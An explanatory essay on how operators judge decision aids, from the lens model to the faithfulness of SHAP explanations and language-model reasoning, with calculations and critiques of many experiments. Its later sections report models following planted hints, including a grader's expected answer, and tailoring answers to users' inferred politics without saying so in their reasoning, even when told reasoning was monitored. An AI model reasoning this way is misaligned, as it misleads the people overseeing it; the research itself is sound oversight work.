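An operator who knows how an aid weighs its evidence can sometimes tell that its answer is wrong, and in which direction. Suppose an aid rates the threat from an unidentified aircraft from 0 to 100, using two cues scored on the same scale: the aircraft's speed and how directly it is heading for the operator's ship. Suppose also that the two cues matter equally, but the aid gives speed 90 percent of the weight. A slow aircraft heading straight for the ship might score 20 for speed and 90 for heading. The aid would then rate the threat at 27, although equal weights would give 55. An operator who sees only the 27 has no reason to question it, but one who also knows the weights can adjust the estimate upwards.

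### The lens model

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how people weigh evidence, often using the lens model. In this model, a judge uses imperfect evidence (cues) to estimate something the judge cannot observe directly (the criterion). A weather forecaster, for example, uses today's temperature and rainfall to estimate tomorrow's weather. The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the model to explain visual perception, building on an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider.

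*Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes an early application of the model to clinical judgement. In 1955 Kenneth Hammond compared patients' IQ scores with estimates by 10 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their answers to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the scores was 0.47. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together exactly, and 0 that they had no straight-line relationship.

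One side of the model describes how strongly each cue is related to the criterion, and the other describes how strongly each cue is related to the judgement. The judge on the second side does not have to be a person, so the same analysis works for an aid.

Researchers put numbers on each side with a regression, which finds the fixed weights that make a weighted sum of the cues fit something as closely as possible. One regression fits the criterion and the other fits the judgements. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that connects the two, which dates from 1964:

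r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

| Term | Definition | What it tells an operator about an aid |
|---|---|---|
| r_a, achievement | Correlation between the judgements and the criterion | How closely the aid's output follows the truth |
| R_e, predictability | Correlation between the criterion and the weighted sum of cues that fits it best | How much a weighted sum of these cues could reveal, whoever does the weighing |
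| R_s, consistency | Correlation between the judgements and the weighted sum of cues that fits them best | How steadily the aid applies one set of weights |
| G, matching | Correlation between the two weighted sums | Whether the aid's weights suit the task |
| C, unmodelled agreement | Correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained | Whether the aid gains accuracy from other information, or from combining the cues in some way other than adding them up |

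Suppose an aid has good cues (R_e = 0.90), nearly ideal weights (G = 0.95) and no unmodelled agreement (C = 0). If its consistency is 0.95, its achievement is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.81. If its consistency falls to 0.70, its achievement falls to 0.60, even though the cues and weights have not changed.

A computer can be inconsistent, even though most programs give the same output for the same input. Noisy sensors can give a program different readings of the same aircraft, and the program's ratings will then vary for no reason the operator can see. Chatbots can vary even when the input is the same, because they usually choose their words partly at random.

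### Failures that look alike

Achievement could also fall to 0.60 because an aid has the wrong weights or because it has weak cues. The table compares the inconsistent aid with an aid that has each of these faults.

| Fault | G | R_e | R_s | r_a | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.81 | Rely on the aid more |
| Inconsistency | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Average several readings of the same case |
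| Wrong weights | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 | Allow for the cue that the aid neglects |
| Weak cues | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.60 | Look for other evidence |

Operators can't distinguish these faults using outcome feedback, because a record of outputs and results only lets them estimate the aid's achievement. Averaging more readings would not help an aid with the wrong weights, and correcting the weights would not help one with weak cues.

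*The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements* shows how the equation can help explain why people's judgements are inaccurate. Nurses assessed patients' risk less accurately in realistic physical simulations than in written cases. They were equally consistent in both, so advice to be more careful and consistent would not have fixed the problem. G was lower in the simulations, which means the nurses used vital signs and symptoms in a way that fitted the real outcomes less well.

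People are often inconsistent, however. Karelaia and Hogarth combined results from 259 tasks in 78 papers and found that achievement averaged 0.55 and consistency 0.80. They estimated that replacing each judge with an equation that applied the judge's own weights every time, a technique known as bootstrapping, would raise average achievement to 0.64. They caution that a proper test needs new cases, because an equation tends to do best on the data used to build it. Still, bootstrapping explains how an aid could outperform an operator while using the operator's own rule.

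### Comparing the operator with the aid

The equation also describes how closely an operator and an aid agree, if the aid's ratings replace the criterion. Suppose the two use the same weights (G = 1), the aid's consistency is 0.95, the operator's is 0.75, and C is zero. Their ratings will correlate at only 0.71. The operator will notice many disagreements and may conclude that the aid follows a different rule. Displaying the aid's weights could correct this mistake, but only if operators know their own weights.

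Designers can make such comparisons before choosing an aid's rule. Bisantz and Pritchett (2003), in *Measuring the fit between human judgments and automated alerting algorithms*, reanalysed an experiment on aircraft collision detection with a version of the lens model that handles several judges at once. They compared people's judgements with those of several algorithms that an alerting system might use. The analysis confirmed the original study's main effects, gave more detail about the information people relied on, and identified how their judgements resembled the algorithms' output and how they differed from it. Resemblance is not always desirable, because an algorithm that makes the same mistakes as its operators will be easy for them to understand but won't catch those mistakes.

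*Human-Automated Judge Learning* (Bass and Pritchett, 2008) introduces a three-phase method for studying how a person works with an automated judge. Participants first judge alone, then see the automation's judgement and can revise their own, and finally try to predict the automation's judgement. Suppose an air traffic controller estimates a 40 percent chance of a conflict between two aircraft and expects the aid's estimate to be 50 percent. The aid's estimate is 80 percent, and the controller revises their own to 60 percent.

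| Measure | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict, or lack of actual similarity | The person's first judgement and the aid's | 40 and 80 |
| Assumed similarity | The person's first judgement and their prediction of the aid's | 40 and 50 |
| Predictive accuracy | The person's prediction and the aid's actual judgement | 50 and 80 |
| Compromise | The person's first and final judgements | 40 and 60 |
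| Adaptation | The person's first judgements early and late in the study | Needs many cases |

The controller wrongly expected the aid to nearly agree. Someone who makes this mistake repeatedly has misunderstood the aid's rule, but may not find out if they check its output only occasionally. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Human-Automated Judgment Learning*, Bass and Pritchett (2002) found a trend for better judges to predict the aid more accurately but to overestimate how closely their own judgements matched its output. Skill at the task therefore doesn't guarantee that someone knows where the aid differs from them.

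The 2008 experiment used a simplified version of the air traffic task. Bass and Pritchett varied whether participants trained with sensor noise and whether the display included information about the automation's strategy. The strategy display affected both conflict and compromise. Participants also learned from the automation over time, and those who were better at the task were again better at predicting the automation's output.

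A change in compromise is not necessarily an improvement. If two judges' ratings vary equally, their average has an achievement of

(r₁ + r₂)/√(2(1 + ρ))

where r₁ and r₂ are their separate achievements and ρ is the correlation between their ratings. Take an operator with an achievement of 0.6 whose ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with the aid's. If the aid's achievement is 0.8, meeting it halfway gives 0.81, far better than the operator alone. If the aid's achievement is 0.3, the same compromise gives 0.52, which is worse than ignoring the aid. A display that persuades operators to compromise more will help with a good aid and do harm with a bad one.

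Over longer periods, people may also come to judge more like the aid before they see its advice. *The Confidence Equation*, in the *Journal of Management Studies*, describes six studies of corporate credit rating in which people's first estimates moved towards an AI system's suggestions over three sessions. Their overall accuracy improved. But such adaptation also makes the operator less independent of the aid, so their agreement is weaker evidence that either is right.

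The lens model can also describe how operators judge the aid itself. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) treats the system's actual trustworthiness as the criterion, which people must infer from the cues available to them. Two people can therefore reach different conclusions about the same system.

### Information about the aid and about the task

Seong and Bisantz (2008), in *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust*, tested whether lens-model information helps people use a poor aid. Participants identified aircraft with aids of varying quality, and some also received feedback about the aid derived from the lens model ("meta-information"). Those who received this feedback performed significantly better than those who didn't, and could compensate for a poor aid. Their trust also matched the aid's quality more closely.

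If the aid gives a cue too little weight, as in the opening example, the operator can compensate by correcting its rating. The operator can only rely on the aid less if its errors are random. Either response could have produced the improvement that Seong and Bisantz found.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from learning the aid's rule. *Trust, Automation, and Feedback* (2012), a chapter about this approach, describes meta-information as covering both a judge's policies and its performance. Someone who learns that an aid performs badly can ignore it without knowing its weights. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to show one group the aid's weights, another its performance, and a third both.

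Such information is a form of cognitive feedback, which tells people how the inputs relate to the truth and how a judge weighs them. Karelaia and Hogarth call the first part "task information" and reserve "cognitive feedback" for the second, which in the studies they reviewed usually meant telling people about their own weights. They analysed 163 tasks that measured performance before and after practice, which averaged about 100 trials. Task information improved G·R_s, the part of achievement that depends on the person. Neither outcome feedback nor information about the judge's weights had a detectable effect.

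The benefit of task information may be modest. G·R_s rose by an average of 0.35 with task information and by 0.28 with no feedback, so much of the gain probably came from practice. The groups also began at different levels, which makes the raw averages hard to compare. Task information still had an effect when Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for starting levels and other differences between the studies, which is stronger evidence that it helps.

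The 1994 experiment *Effects of cognitive feedback components* likewise found that people needed task information to improve. *On the effectiveness of cognitive feedback from an interface agent*, a study of diagnosing faults in industrial machinery, found that the feedback had no effect on performance or mental effort. But that study had only ten participants, all experts, who may have already known most of the information.

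These results concern people learning to make their own judgements, but they suggest a problem with showing an aid's weights alone. In the opening example, an operator would recognise the split of 90 and 10 percent as wrong only if they knew that speed and heading matter equally. Otherwise, they might even learn to judge aircraft by those weights.

An experiment in *The Effect of Information Analysis Automation Display Content on Human Judgment Performance* (Bass, Baumgart and Shepley, 2013) fits this explanation. Thirty-two participants judged the probability that two aircraft would come into conflict horizontally. They and the automation both relied on noisy sensor data. The experiment tested the effect of adding information about the automation's strategy, variability in the task environment, or both. All participants judged better after seeing the automation's output. Those who also saw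 how much the cues varied did significantly better than those who saw only the automation's probability estimate.

Variability in sensor readings matters because it affects the chance of a conflict. Suppose a conflict means two aircraft passing within 5 miles of each other, and the readings imply that they will pass 7 miles apart. If the error in that figure follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 mile, the chance of a conflict is about 2 percent. With a standard deviation of 4 miles, it is about 31 percent. An aid that treats the readings as exact would give the same answer in both cases. An operator who sees how noisy the readings are can tell that the second case is more dangerous, but could not learn this from a description of the aid's strategy unless it also mentioned the noise.

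Bass and colleagues recommend showing this kind of task information when noise affects the automation's judgements. Their evidence for showing the strategy is weaker, because the gain they describe came with the variability information. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a modest benefit from showing the strategy. This experiment and the 2008 one suggest that seeing the strategy can change how people respond to an aid without necessarily making them more accurate.

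An aid's reasons may also add little because the operator can already see them. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants had to identify a hostile ship and the kind of hostile behaviour it was showing. Their response times suggest that they processed the automation's reasons, but their accuracy didn't improve. When they picked the correct ship, they also picked the correct behaviour 93 percent of the time. The automation may have helped mainly by drawing their attention to the right ship, after which they needed no explanation. Keeping track of past moves may also have left them too little mental capacity to use the reasons.

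Displays can improve judgement without teaching people anything new about the task. Baumgart (2012), in *A conceptual framework to guide the design and evaluation of human interaction*, compared displays that helped people perceive the cues with displays that helped them understand what the cues meant. People judged air traffic conflicts in one task and the quality of care for high blood pressure in another. Help with understanding produced higher achievement in both tasks, mainly because people became more consistent. In the blood-pressure task, participants agreed with one another less when they received a finished automated assessment than when they had either kind of help with the cues.

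### Weights, thresholds and intermediate results

The simplest rule to display is a weighted sum, such as the hiring formula that gave ability 50 percent of the weight and the interview 10 percent. But the percentages alone don't show which measure most affects how candidates compare. Suppose applicants' ability scores all fall within 5 points of each other, while their interview scores range over 80 points. Ability can then change the total by at most 2.5 points and the interview can change it by 8, so the interview matters more in this group despite its smaller weight. A display could keep operators from misreading the weights by showing how many points each measure adds to each candidate's total.

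The format of the rule seems to matter less than its content. In *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality* (Oduor, 2006), people managed a simulated city with an aid that suggested where to add hospitals, housing and other facilities. Participants saw the aid's algorithm as text, as a diagram or not at all. Showing the algorithm affected their trust in the aid, whether it appeared as text or as a diagram. Display format also had little effect on judgement in the 1994 experiment on cognitive feedback, and Bartlett and McCarley's experiments with different ways of showing confidence had a similar result.

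Knowing an aid's alarm threshold tells the operator whether to expect mainly false alarms or mainly missed targets. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* tested this with two versions of an automated target recognition system, one of which gave more false alarms. The researchers told one group about the system's bias but not another. The information changed how the system's bias affected the participants' own bias, but it did not significantly change their sensitivity. This makes sense, because a threshold gives general information about the aid and no evidence about the object on the screen.

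The same experiment shows how easily the effect of practice can be mistaken for a benefit of automation. Participants were right 70 percent of the time in their first block without the system and 81 or 82 percent with it, but they reached 84 percent in their second block without it.

Intermediate results are the values an aid calculates on the way to its answer, such as those shown as bars for each capability in the uninhabited-vehicle task. Unlike a general statement of the weights, they can reveal bad inputs, such as the false height the autothrottle used on Turkish Airlines flight 1951.

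Intermediate results may be most useful when the operator has a recommendation to check against them. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues had 142 students do the vehicle task with different amounts of additional information, with or without a recommendation. They expected the information to help more without a recommendation, because participants would have to work out the answer for themselves. Participants without a recommendation did seem to examine the information more closely, but it improved decisions only for those who had one. Perhaps checking a proposed answer for errors is easier than working out an answer from the same figures.

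### Rules that weights cannot describe

A weighted sum is misleading when the importance of one cue depends on another. Suppose an alarm should sound only if two aircraft are at the same altitude and converging. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. A regression gives the two conditions equal weight, and its weighted sum correlates 0.82 with the correct answer. An aid that follows the rule perfectly therefore has an R_s of 0.82 and appears somewhat inconsistent, although it always gives the same answer in the same situation.

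In this example, R_e is also 0.82 and G is 1, so the first part of the lens model equation comes to 0.67. C is 1, so the second part adds the other 0.33, and achievement is a perfect 1. But telling the operator that each condition has a weight of 50 percent would misleadingly suggest that converging aircraft at different altitudes deserve half an alarm. The sentence "both conditions must hold" is shorter and correct. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues warn that when cues don't combine additively, it may be impossible to say how important each one is.

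The linear model often works well enough despite this limitation. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, left C out of their analysis because it had averaged only 0.08 in earlier research. But C may matter more when experts make the judgments. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, it averaged 0.17 in tasks that involved experts and 0.03 in tasks that involved novices. Experts may have combined the cues in ways that a weighted sum doesn't capture, or used information that the researchers had not recorded. An aid that copied only the experts' weights would lose this knowledge, and displaying those weights would not show the operator what was missing.

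Changes in the environment are another difficulty. The right and wrong weights in the opening example, like the two hiring rules, give similar answers only while the cues are correlated. If speed and heading vary equally and have a correlation of 0.8, G is 0.97, and the mistake hardly matters. If the correlation disappears, perhaps because an opponent starts sending slow aircraft, G falls to 0.78. The display would show the same weights before and after the change, so to notice the problem, the operator would need to know that speed and heading are no longer correlated.

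Some rules are also too long to display usefully. People seem to struggle with many cues even when they choose their own weights. Karelaia and Hogarth found that G averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more, though the tasks also differed in other ways. Interactions between cues make a rule longer. Ten cues have 45 possible pairs, any of which might interact, and ten yes-or-no cues have 1,024 combinations. An operator with 25 seconds to decide can check a few bars on a graph but not a table of that size. Models that learn from data may have billions of weights, few of which mean anything to a person on their own. Designers of such aids usually replace the rule with a short explanation, which may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

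## When the displayed reasoning is not the reasoning used

A model that learns from data has no short rule to show, because training adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples, and nobody decides what each number stands for. A random forest, for instance, combines the answers of many decision trees, often hundreds, each of which puts a case through its own series of yes-or-no questions. An operator could read every tree and still be unable to explain a single result to a customer.

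The explanation on the screen therefore comes from a different procedure than the advice does. A program may calculate it by testing how the model responds to different inputs, or a language model may write it. The explanation can be inaccurate when the model is right and accurate when the model is wrong.

Faithfulness is how accurately a displayed explanation describes the process that produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader. Suppose a bank's decision aid rejects an applicant mainly because of her postcode, but the explanation cites her low income. A loan officer would find this explanation plausible, although it is unfaithful. An explanation that cited the day of the week she applied would seem absurd, but if it were faithful, it would reveal a serious fault in the aid.

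Readers can't easily tell whether the reasoning they see is the reasoning the system used. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people a language model's answers to exam problems. Some participants also saw the reasoning the model had written before answering. Others saw an argument for the answer that a different model wrote afterwards, which could not have been part of how the first model reached its answer. In 83 percent of cases, participants shown the later argument said it helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5 percent for the original reasoning.

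### Feature attribution on a small example

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. A common method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. For a hypothetical model that prices used cars by age and mileage, SHAP would calculate how much each contributed to a car's predicted price.

| | Low mileage | High mileage |
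|---|---|---|
| Newer car | $20,000 | $14,000 |
| Older car | $10,000 | $8,000 |

If the four kinds of car are equally common, the average price is $13,000. For a newer car with low mileage, the model predicts a price of $20,000, and SHAP divides the extra $7,000 between age and mileage.

SHAP calculates each input's contribution by adding the inputs one at a time and averaging over those not yet added. Newer cars have an average price of $17,000, which is $4,000 above the average for all cars, so adding age first accounts for $4,000. Adding mileage then accounts for the other $3,000. In the opposite order, low mileage brings the average to $15,000, a gain of $2,000, and age adds $5,000. Averaging the two orders gives $4,500 for age and $2,500 for mileage. Ten inputs have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so practical programs use shortcuts or samples.

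The operator sees two bars, which add up exactly to the difference between this car's price and the average car's. An operator can easily read too much into them. Suppose the operator must decide whether the car is worth more than $15,000, then learns that the odometer is faulty and the true mileage is high. The model's price for a newer car with high mileage is $14,000, but subtracting the mileage bar from the original price gives $17,500, which is still above the limit. The bar compares this car with an average one, and it combines the $6,000 that low mileage adds to a newer car with the $2,000 it adds to an older one.

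The bars don't apply to other cars either. For an older car with the same low mileage, the mileage bar would be $1,500. They also don't show what buyers value. If nearly all newer cars have low mileage, training could produce a model that uses only age, because age alone would predict prices well. The mileage bar would then be zero for every car. That would describe the model accurately, but an operator who concluded that mileage doesn't affect prices would be wrong.

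### An experiment with car prices

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested SHAP explanations on a task much like this one. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw a random forest's answer, and could then change their own. About half also saw a SHAP explanation, and nobody received feedback. The model had been right for 98 percent of test cars, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to make it wrong half the time.

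With two possible answers, an aid that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so it could help only if the explanations let people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 1.0 of the 12 cars and from a wrong answer to a right one on 0.6.

Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can increase overreliance, because people who find an aid transparent trust it more and hold it more responsible for the outcome. Their evidence that the explanations themselves did harm is weak. The correlation between seeing the explanations and switching to wrong answers was 0.105, which accounts for about 1 percent of the variation and could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200. The evidence is stronger that people who rated the aid as more transparent switched more often, to both right and wrong answers.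 But the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, and they collected the ratings after the task. People who had already followed the aid may have been more inclined to rate it as transparent.

### Why predicting the model is a misleading test

Researchers often test an explanation by asking people to use it to predict the model's output. This seems reasonable, since someone who understands a rule should be able to apply it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared this test with the decisions people actually make with an aid's help.

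The simulated aid judged from a photograph whether a meal's fat content was above a certain percentage. One kind of explanation showed four meals that the aid classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognized. In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the aid's answer. In the second, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them received both a recommendation and explanations.

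| Measure | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the aid's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people predicting the aid | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people judging meals | 37% | 63% |
| Correct judgements when the aid was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgements when the aid was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A designer who measured only predictions would have found no difference between the two explanations. Asking the people who judged meals which explanation they preferred would have been more misleading, because most chose the one that left them more vulnerable to the aid's mistakes.

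The prediction test probably misleads because it makes people study the explanation, while someone judging a meal is thinking about the meal. In a follow-up, 11 people judged meals while describing their thoughts aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction test. The group was very small, but talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention to them.

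Explanations helped overall in this study. People judged 74 percent of meals correctly with them, 68 percent with the recommendation alone and 46 percent with no aid. But the researchers designed the explanations to match the aid's mistakes. When the aid mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, the similar meals shown as an explanation were a visible clue to the error, which an unfaithful explanation might have hidden by showing more churros.

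### How a language model's written reasoning relates to its answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The model receives the question, along with any instructions, documents or earlier messages, and generates its reply one word or part of a word at a time. Each choice depends on all the text so far, including what the model has just written. If the question is how far someone runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints on each of three days, the model might write that he runs 180 metres a day and 540 metres over three days, and then give 540 metres as its answer.

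The model may have reached 540 by multiplying, as an operator would naturally conclude. The written 180 was available as an input when the model produced the answer, but so was everything else in the prompt, and the calculation behind each word does not appear in the text. If the prompt had mentioned that a colleague thought the answer was 540, the model could have copied that figure and produced exactly the same reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that several recent models became more accurate when meaningless filler text came before their answers, which suggests that they can do useful work that no reader could follow.

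Operators often don't see the model's original reasoning text. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic display what seems to be a summary instead. A summary can leave out something that the original mentioned.

Even when people can read a model's full reasoning text, they are poor at telling which sentences influenced later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed single sentences from two models' reasoning and had the models regenerate a later sentence. They then asked 80 people with university degrees which of four earlier sentences had changed the later one when removed. Participants chose correctly 29 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

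One sample question, about the same sprints, shows why this was hard. The later sentence gave the length of each sprint as 60 metres. Removing an earlier sentence that gave the same length made no difference, probably because the figure was also in the question. The sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" mattered instead. Without it, the model planned its next move rather than restating the distance.

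This is good evidence that readers can't work out a model's process from its text alone, but it doesn't show that they would misjudge what determined the final answer. The experiment measured changes in individual sentences, and a sentence can change without affecting the answer, especially on arithmetic problems that the models always solved.

### Planting a hint

In a more direct test of faithfulness, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. They count the reasoning as unfaithful if it explains the new answer entirely on other grounds.

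In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave this test to 12 models from 2025 and early 2026, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the kind of hint, but larger models were not consistently more faithful.

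| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% |

The sixth hint moved the target answer to the first position. Young left it out of this comparison because it rarely changed an answer.

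The hints may not have caused all of the switches. Any change in a prompt can alter a model's answer, and a model that moved at random to one of the other three options would pick the hinted one a third of the time. In those cases, reasoning that didn't mention the hint would be faithful.

Displayed reasoning is still informative at these rates. Suppose irrelevant hints determine 10 percent of an aid's answers, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 70 percent of those cases and never otherwise. Among 1,000 answers, 30 would be determined by a hint that the reasoning leaves out, and 900 would not be determined by a hint. An operator who sees no mention of a hint can lower the estimated chance that one determined the answer from 10 percent to about 3 percent (30 of 930). With an acknowledgement rate of 35.5 percent, the estimate would fall only to about 7 percent.

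Models acknowledged hints much less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. A rough keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6 percent of the answers that followed. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero, so an operator who read only that model's answers would not learn that a hint had been present.

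The rates also depend on how faithfulness is scored. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and obtained faithfulness rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 percent. Some methods accepted any mention of the hint, while stricter ones required the reasoning to depend on it. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by one method and seventh by another. Operators would therefore learn little from a single faithfulness figure on a product sheet unless the sheet also explained how it was measured.

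### Cues that arrive through tools

Misleading cues can also come from outside the question. A language model working as an agent may search a user's emails or open documents, and what it reads there can affect its answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested 15 models in such situations. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the model saw evidence of the user's political leanings either in the user's message or in the results of a tool. The evidence was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them.

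The researchers then checked whether the reasoning behind answers that matched the user's preference included an explicit intention to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, this was less common when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less common when the model had to infer the preference. The difference between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce it.

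Coincidence could explain part of the difference. Each question had two sides, so an answer could match the user's preference even if the evidence had no effect. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model took a firm position without any evidence about the user. But if evidence from tools had less influence, more of the matches would be accidental, and there would be less tailoring to report in the reasoning.

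Anyone can download the weights of all the models in these hint and preference tests, so the rates may not apply to commercial systems whose original reasoning is hidden from outside researchers.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this method, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. A written explanation always leaves things out, and one that omits an influence may still describe the rest of the process correctly. This is a fair point about what the test measures, but the omission still matters to operators, because someone who doesn't know that an expert's opinion determined the answer can't decide to disregard that opinion.

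### Whether visible reasoning helps people catch errors

While the hint and preference tests measure models, other experiments measure how visible reasoning affects its readers' decisions. One risk is that it may lead them to ignore what they know. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to screen 40 job candidates with advice from a language model. For the first 20, participants and the model both saw scores for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the model did not have this score. Participants always made their own decision before seeing the advice.

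Once participants had the extra score, they agreed with the model 77.3 percent of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3 percent with a short version and 81.7 percent with a long one. They should have been relying on the model less at this point, so the increase is a bad sign, although it is modest, at less than one candidate in 20.

The extra score raised accuracy by 18.2 percent without reasoning, 16.2 percent with short reasoning and 15.0 percent with long reasoning. Chen, Gao and Liang take this as evidence that the reasoning crowded out people's own knowledge. But these figures measure improvement from the first half of the task to the second, and displayed reasoning had already modestly improved accuracy in the first half. That left less room for improvement in the second, so the figures probably exaggerate the harm.

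Palod and colleagues tested whether explanations help people who can't solve a problem themselves. They gave high school graduates eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an answer from the language model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. Five groups of 25 people each saw a different kind of explanation. The last two columns are calculated from the average rates, counting acceptance of a correct answer as a hit.

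| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Original reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Later argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Later arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

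In the paper's results, people who saw the original reasoning accepted more correct answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. They could tell correct answers from wrong ones (d′) about as well as people who saw arguments on both sides, and differed mainly in being more inclined to agree. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only arguments on both sides improve their ability to tell the difference.

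All of these differences are uncertain because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 7 percentage points between two groups. The two-sided explanation is promising if accepting a wrong answer is the more serious mistake, but it needs a larger test.

### Which errors readers notice

Readers catch some faults in reasoning much more often than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one moral judgement by a model, with reasoning that was either sound or contained a deliberate error. When asked whether the reasoning had an error, 69 percent noticed a contradiction and 66 percent noticed an invented detail, but only 39 percent noticed that an important step or fact was missing. When the reasoning was sound, 15.5 percent reported an error.

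This is a problem for anyone hoping to spot unfaithful reasoning by reading it carefully, because an unmentioned hint is also an omission. The participants were even asked directly about errors, which readers normally aren't. A confident tone made people less likely to notice errors, but it did not change how much they said they trusted the model.

The layout of the reasoning may also matter. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people compared six formats, and some of the texts contained planted errors.

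| Format | Located the planted error | Reported an error in sound reasoning | Liked best overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |

People did best with plain steps, but slightly more of them preferred the plan. As with the meals, asking people what they like would be a poor way to choose a display. The sample was small, and the formats differed in length and wording, so the layout may not explain the whole difference. The experiment measured only whether people could find mistakes in the text, and a reader could find every mistake without learning whether the model had used that text to reach its answer.

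Twenty volunteers in *LLM4Trust* (2026) were 29 percent more accurate, and also more confident, when they answered questions about evaluating trust with a language model's explanations than without them. But accuracy can rise simply because people adopt the conclusions of a model that is usually right.

### Checking an explanation against the case

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if the operator can check what it claims. If a model explains an answer of 540 as 60 times three times three, the operator can check the multiplication, which supports the answer even if the model copied it from a colleague's message. A checkable explanation is like a proof, whose validity doesn't depend on how its author came up with it.

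Lim and colleagues cite two earlier findings that limit this reply: explanations help only when people can verify the answer, and people verify only when it takes little enough effort. Checking takes the least effort when an explanation makes a few specific claims and the operator can compare each one with something already in view. Participants could check the similar meals just by looking from one photograph to another, but most participants lacked the knowledge to check the physics in the exam problems.

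As a rough calculation, suppose an aid is wrong one time in ten, and acting on a wrong answer wastes an hour. A check that catches 69 percent of errors, the rate for contradictions in Park and colleagues' experiment, saves about four minutes per answer on average. At the 39 percent rate for omissions, it saves a little over two. A check that takes longer than it saves is worthwhile only if errors have worse consequences than a wasted hour.

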